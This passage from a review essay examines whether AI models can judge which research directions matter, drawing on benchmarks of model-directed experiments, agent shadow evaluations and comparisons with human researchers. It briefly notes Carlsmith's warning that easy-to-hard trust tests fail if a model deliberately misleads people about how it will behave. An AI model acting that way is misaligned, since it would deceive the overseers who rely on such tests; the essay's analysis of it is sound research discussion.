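Trehan and Chopra also took the cases where models had consistently preferred the alternative and asked seven of the models which direction the authors would choose. The models still consistently picked the alternative in 73% of these cases and consistently switched to the authors' direction in only 7%.

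In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished what a project should do next from what its authors would do. The project was a scientific assistant that sent each task to the right specialist agent 90% of the time. When asked what the project should do next, the model chose to make long tasks more reliable, because ten steps at 90% each would all succeed only about 35% of the time. When asked what the authors would do, it chose their actual suggestion, better software for coordinating the agents, because this addressed a weakness in their results.

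Models can distinguish what they would recommend from what they expect other people to choose, but they usually give the same answer for both. They may have expected the authors to agree with them. The wording of the question may also have little effect on how they compare two directions, in which case asking more carefully about importance would not help much.

*Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (Roytburg and Shi, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds little evidence on this question. Roytburg and Shi tested whether models could propose ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what it contributes. A commenter pointed out that one figure lists a paper from December 2025 as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released two months earlier. Even without this problem, choosing ablations for an existing paper would test experiment design more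 than the ability to judge which problems are important.

### Better designs for less valuable questions

The clearest evidence that good design and good questions don't always go together is from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser. They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics, yielding over 260 usable proposals in total.

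Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. Separately, they judged which study would teach people more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

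The models got much better at designing studies. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 almost all the new leading models beat him. Early models might compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although the two groups could differ in many other ways. Newer models looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected by a policy.

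The models' questions did not improve in the same way. Graders found them substantially less valuable than Snyder's, even when the designs were outstanding. If the same is true in AI safety, the team should let a model design studies before letting one choose the problems.

The human graders generally preferred Snyder's questions, but they did not consistently agree about which questions were better. For example, if two graders each preferred Snyder's question 70% of the time and chose the exceptions independently, they would agree on 58% of pairs. All of the agreement beyond 50% would come from their general preference for Snyder's questions, and they would have no common view about which of the models' questions were better than his.

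Hall and Myers therefore doubt that the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful target for AI. They suggest people may value a research question partly because a person asked it. The comparison also favoured Snyder, because his papers were already highly cited, whereas the models' proposals had not been selected as the best of a career. Given that advantage, the models' success at design is more impressive, and it is less surprising that they failed to find better questions.

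Politics is probably a harder field than AI safety in one way, since nobody has to agree on what the study of politics is for. The safety team can at least say that it wants to prevent certain accidents. But the team has the same trouble agreeing on which of two studies would do more to prevent accidents in ten years, because researchers have no past results from which they could learn to agree.

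### When "important" means "experts would call it important"

Suppose the team asks a model, "Is the study of saved copies important?" The model has mostly seen the word "important" in introductions, reviews and grant applications, where people use it to recommend research, so it may have learned to predict whether researchers would call the study important. That prediction is still useful if researchers judge well. Baig and colleagues point out that a model that predicts expert judgements could replace some of the feedback researchers give one another. But such a model would repeat experts' shared mistakes and could not show them what they had overlooked.

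In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) suspect that citations, though they look like a more objective substitute, are a flawed measure of taste. They also found that models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations. Citations may be a flawed measure because, as Trehan and Chopra write, they depend heavily on the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of the journal or conference, and personal networks. A model could learn to forecast all of these without learning which research is valuable.

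The Scientist AI has a better starting point because Bengio and colleagues want it to treat a reviewer's praise for a study only as evidence about the study's value.

This works well for a claim such as "This drug lowers blood pressure", because the dataset can also contain blood pressure measurements, which show how far to trust the people who make such claims. For "This study is important", almost all the evidence is people's opinions, and there are no comparable measurements to check them against.

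A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 30% of research directions are valuable, and ten researchers all call one of them important. The probability that it is valuable depends on how their opinions arose:

| Assumption about the researchers | Probability that the direction is valuable |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently and praises 80% of valuable directions and 50% of others | 98% |
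| All ten repeat one judgement of this quality | 41% |
| They are as likely to praise a worthless direction as a valuable one | 30% |

An ideal predictor would learn which assumption was right from past research directions whose value was known. If nobody finds out which directions were valuable, the records of praise fit all three assumptions about equally well, apart from clues about who copied whom. Even a perfectly honest predictor would then have to rely on its prior.

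The separation of claims from facts helps much more if the team first defines importance as a fact about the world. It could use any of these statements:

- "If the team finishes the study, the company will delay the release."
- "By 2031, at least three leading developers will run safety tests on copies saved during training."
- "By 2031, a model that passed its safety tests will cause a serious accident that this study would have prevented."

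The predictor's estimates can now differ openly from expert opinion. If all ten researchers praise the study but companies rarely change their plans because of such work, the predictor can give the first statement a 5% probability.

None of the statements captures everything the team cares about, and those that are easier to check tend to leave out more. For example, a company might delay a release for a bad reason, and developers might adopt a test because it is cheap. The statement about an accident is closest to what the team wants, but it is the hardest to check because it depends on what would have happened under different circumstances.

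The team could instead ask whether researchers in 2040, knowing how things had turned out, would consider the study worth its cost. Their answer would still be an opinion, but a better-informed one. The team would have to say which researchers it meant. Carlsmith raises the same problem for the goal of matching the best experts, asking "top-human-expert alignment research according to who?"

Relying on today's experts could also make their views harder to change. Musgrave raises this worry in *The Machine Starts* about using AI to review political science papers, since the standards written into a prompt might permanently favour the views that were dominant when people wrote it. If AI safety funders used a predictor of expert opinion, unpopular research directions would get less money and so produce fewer results that could change the experts' minds. Later training data would then make those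 directions look even less promising.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about finding ways to trust AI judgements that people cannot check directly. If people can evaluate problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a model on the easiest level and test it on the second. Success on the second is some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. He warns that this method fails if the model is deliberately misleading people about how it will behave.

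The safety team could run a similar test across time by training a predictor only on records up to 2018, having it forecast which safety research developers would be using in 2026, and comparing the answers with what happened. If the predictor did well, the team would have some reason to trust a similar forecast for 2034. But many of the 2026 forecasts would depend on the same event, the rise of large language models. A predictor that happened to have predicted that event could get fifty directions right for that reason alone, and the team would have learned little about how well it could forecast directions that depend on something else.

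## Whether choosing well depends on doing the work

The safety team could have people or agents run the experiments and give its predictor only their written reports. Advocates of agents expect this to make the predictor's advice worse, because experimenters learn things that never get into a report. If they are right, a model that directs experiments through somebody else should do worse than the same model running them itself.

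### Directing experiments without running them

Jaffe and Sherburn made this comparison in October 2026 with TasteVal, their benchmark in which one model, the Researcher, designs experiments and a second, the Coder, carries them out. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether a person or a model wrote the experiment description. One monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

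In one sample task, the Researcher chooses training text for a small language model. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The score is how well the trained model predicts clean text, averaged over the languages. The Researcher might start with equal amounts of each language, see which ones the model predicts worst, then filter out spam or change the shares.

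The benchmark has eight tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same Coder within the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert finishes with a score of 100 after 40 hours and the model reaches 100 after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes with 80 after 40 hours and the expert had passed 80 after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. For models far from the expert's level, Jaffe and Sherburn link several such comparisons through reference models.

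| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |

In the last column, a crude starting solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, but its final scores were only about 14% higher. The two figures can differ this much because scores rise slowly late in a run. If the expert's score rises from 0.9 to 1.0 between hours 20 and 40, a model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 at hour 20. Its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 10% higher. The intervals are wide because results varied greatly among the eight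 tasks.

These figures show that a model can direct experiments very well without coding them. To see whether coding them would have helped, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 work as a single agent that directed the experiments, wrote and ran the code, and read its own logs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the Coder multiplier to the single-agent one is 0.69 to 1.67, so doing the coding might still make the model up to 45% more efficient, or considerably less efficient.

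This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from hands-on work, at least on tasks like these. It also fits Kanke's finding that agents forecast their own experiments no better than fresh copies that had seen only the paper and the plans. However, the single agent made about three times as many training runs as the split arrangement, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to chase random fluctuations in the score. It also cost less, at $101 a run in model fees compared with $190.

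People may depend more than models on contact with the work. While the Coder was busy, Researchers could ask another model about its progress. Every human expert asked questions, with a median of 28 per run. Only 69% of model runs included any questions, and those had a median of 4. The experts may have needed the details to choose well, or may only have wanted to know whether a slow step was stuck. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test experts who coded their own experiments, so the human baseline may understate how well people choose when they do the coding themselves.

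The Researcher, Opus 5.5, was also much closer to the work than a predictor that ranks a list once, because it proposed about 24 experiments per run and could read the results of each before designing the next. It was also an agent, because it pursued the highest possible score over many steps, searched the web and kept notes. The comparison therefore separates choosing experiments from coding them, but not from pursuing a goal.

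### When nobody supplies a score

TasteVal also gives the Researcher its problem and a quick, reliable way to check each solution. The safety team would have neither if it began with a vague worry about models that recognise tests.

For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and told the Researcher only that somebody would score its work. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scoring rule and their results might have fallen just as much without it.

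Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is part of turning a worry into a research question, so Opus 4.5's difficulty is a reason to expect trouble when a problem is less well defined.

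Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score. They took one question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question, and researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed its output. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works alongside the original study without seeing it.

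One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes materially less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments.

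The reviewers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But they thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the reviewers also found the proposed directions impressive.

The agents then dropped their best ideas too easily. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly using data it had altered artificially. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could work. The paper's reviewer called this "a huge leap", but he agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so its main mistake was generalizing from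 them.

These agents fixed problems with their chips, ran hundreds of experiments and could read every log, but this hands-on work evidently did not teach them when a failed experiment was a good reason to abandon an idea. Yet the same model came close to the expert baseline in TasteVal, where a score showed whether an idea had worked. Doing the work therefore seems to matter less than having a way to judge it, although the two studies also differed in length, tools and whether the model had to write a paper.

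Two rejected papers are limited evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and could not say that they had failed to answer the question, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, which could have influenced the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, although that agent did find realistic data. They did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

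### Comparing next steps with those of Anthropic's researchers

Choosing a research direction often means deciding what to do next in the middle of a project. In its June report, Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on such decisions. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing.

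Anthropic selected 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It picked the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

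Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so those numbers don't show that the models choose better than researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The safety team wouldn't know in advance which of its steps were detours. Suppose a fifth of them were, and a model performed at these rates. Always following the model would give a better step 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 29% of the time. For the model's step to be better more than half the time, over two-thirds of the team's steps would have to be detours. The team would do better to consult the model only when the team had some other reason to think its work was going wrong.

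Another weakness is that the judge could see what happened after the researcher's choice but had to predict where the models' suggestions would have led, because nobody carried them out. The judge, a Claude model, may also prefer the kind of step that other Claude models suggest. The low figure for strong moments shows that it didn't always do so, but it could still have been wrong about any particular case.

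Even so, this comparison is the most like consulting a predictor between experiments. The models read a record of someone else's work and had to decide what should come next. If the judge was roughly right, the record often contained enough information to avoid a detour. The researchers' success at other moments may have come from tacit knowledge missing from the record, but it may also reflect how Anthropic selected those moments.

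### Forecasting the next result

A scaffold that consults a predictor between experiments would mostly use it to forecast the next experiment's result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 such forecasts, using experiments from 120 TasteVal runs on four tasks. The model received the task, the description of the next experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the earlier ones in the same run, and predicted the next score.

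They divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if scores had changed by 0.02 on average and a forecast missed by 0.01, the error was 0.5. Because the same experiment doesn't always give the same score, they also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much error a perfect forecaster would still have.

| Forecast | Average error |
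|---|---|
| The same as the last score | 0.61 |
| The same as the best score so far | 0.56 |
| Recent models | about 0.41 |
| A perfect forecaster, at least | 0.21 |

Models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and making the best possible forecast. Their error is about a quarter lower than the error from repeating the best score so far, which needs no AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether giving these forecasts to a Researcher would improve its choices. They found that Opus 5.0 did better when it generated more text between experiments. In one version, the model had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, although the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement. In these runs, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results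 and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It also searched the literature more widely, so the predictions may not have caused any improvement.

Forecasts could also correct some models' failure to check results by repeating experiments, which made them worse than the experts at interpreting results. Early on, the strongest experts repeated an experiment to measure how much its score varied, and they later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated anything. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new method beats the old one by 0.01 in a single run of each. If the team had no earlier reason to favour either method, the chance that the new one is really better is only about 64%. A scaffold that calculated this chance could order a repeat before building on the result.

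A predictor might likewise have stopped the agent with the failed alarms from giving up so early. Suppose each of six approaches has a 30% chance of working. The agent tests each one with a weak experiment that gives a positive result 40% of the time if the approach works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a negative result, the probability that an approach works is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%

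If the approaches succeed or fail independently, six negative results still leave a 78% chance that at least one approach works. If the results came from a much stronger experiment, which detects a working approach 90% of the time, that chance would be only 24%. An agent that knew these numbers would improve its experiment before concluding that nothing worked.

The agents already had some of this advice. Kirgis and colleagues had them send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it wrote in its final review that six failed signals did not rule out others. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It is hard to tell how good a reviewer the copy was, because it had no good paper to accept and might have rejected any paper.

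Putting the decision in a scaffold could help with this, because its code could enforce a rule without exceptions. For example, the rule could be to abandon a direction only if the predictor's estimate of its chance of working falls below, say, 5%. In the shadow evaluations, a rule required the agent to explore for 48 hours before it began writing, but a second agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient.

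But the rule would only keep the direction open. Somebody would still have to think of a better experiment or another way to frame the question, which is what the agents did worst after their first ideas failed. The researchers who ran the study disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. A predictor would help most with the last two. If the agents lacked creativity, the scaffold would also need a better source of proposals.

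### What earlier practice might add

A model that has never worked on the current project may still have learned a lot from practice on other projects. Comparing the split arrangement with the single agent can't measure this, because both used Opus 4.8 and so had the same training.

The kinds of solutions that models chose give some indication of what they needed to know. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published methods, and a few substantially changed a published method. None contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, which included failed ideas.

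The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method. Beating the expert baseline therefore required good choices among known methods, which a system could in principle learn about from a fixed set of records. Knowing which combinations to try might still take practice. These results are poor evidence about projects that need a new method, because 40 hours on one chip may have been too little for anyone to develop one.

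Researchers could measure the value of practice by training two copies of a model on the same records, letting only one also practise research, and having both direct new projects through the same Coder. They could then let a third copy that had not practised research run its own experiments, to see whether experience on the current project makes up for the lack of practice.

Experiments on this question would also have to let the models choose the problem. In TasteVal and the shadow evaluations, people supplied it, and Anthropic's models joined investigations that researchers had already begun. Contact with the work could matter more for finding a problem than for solving one. The Coder in TasteVal can report what happened but not what it thinks the results mean, which matters little when everyone knows which score to improve. But on the safety team's project, a report limited to the requested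 measurements might leave out the odd behaviour that should have become the next problem.
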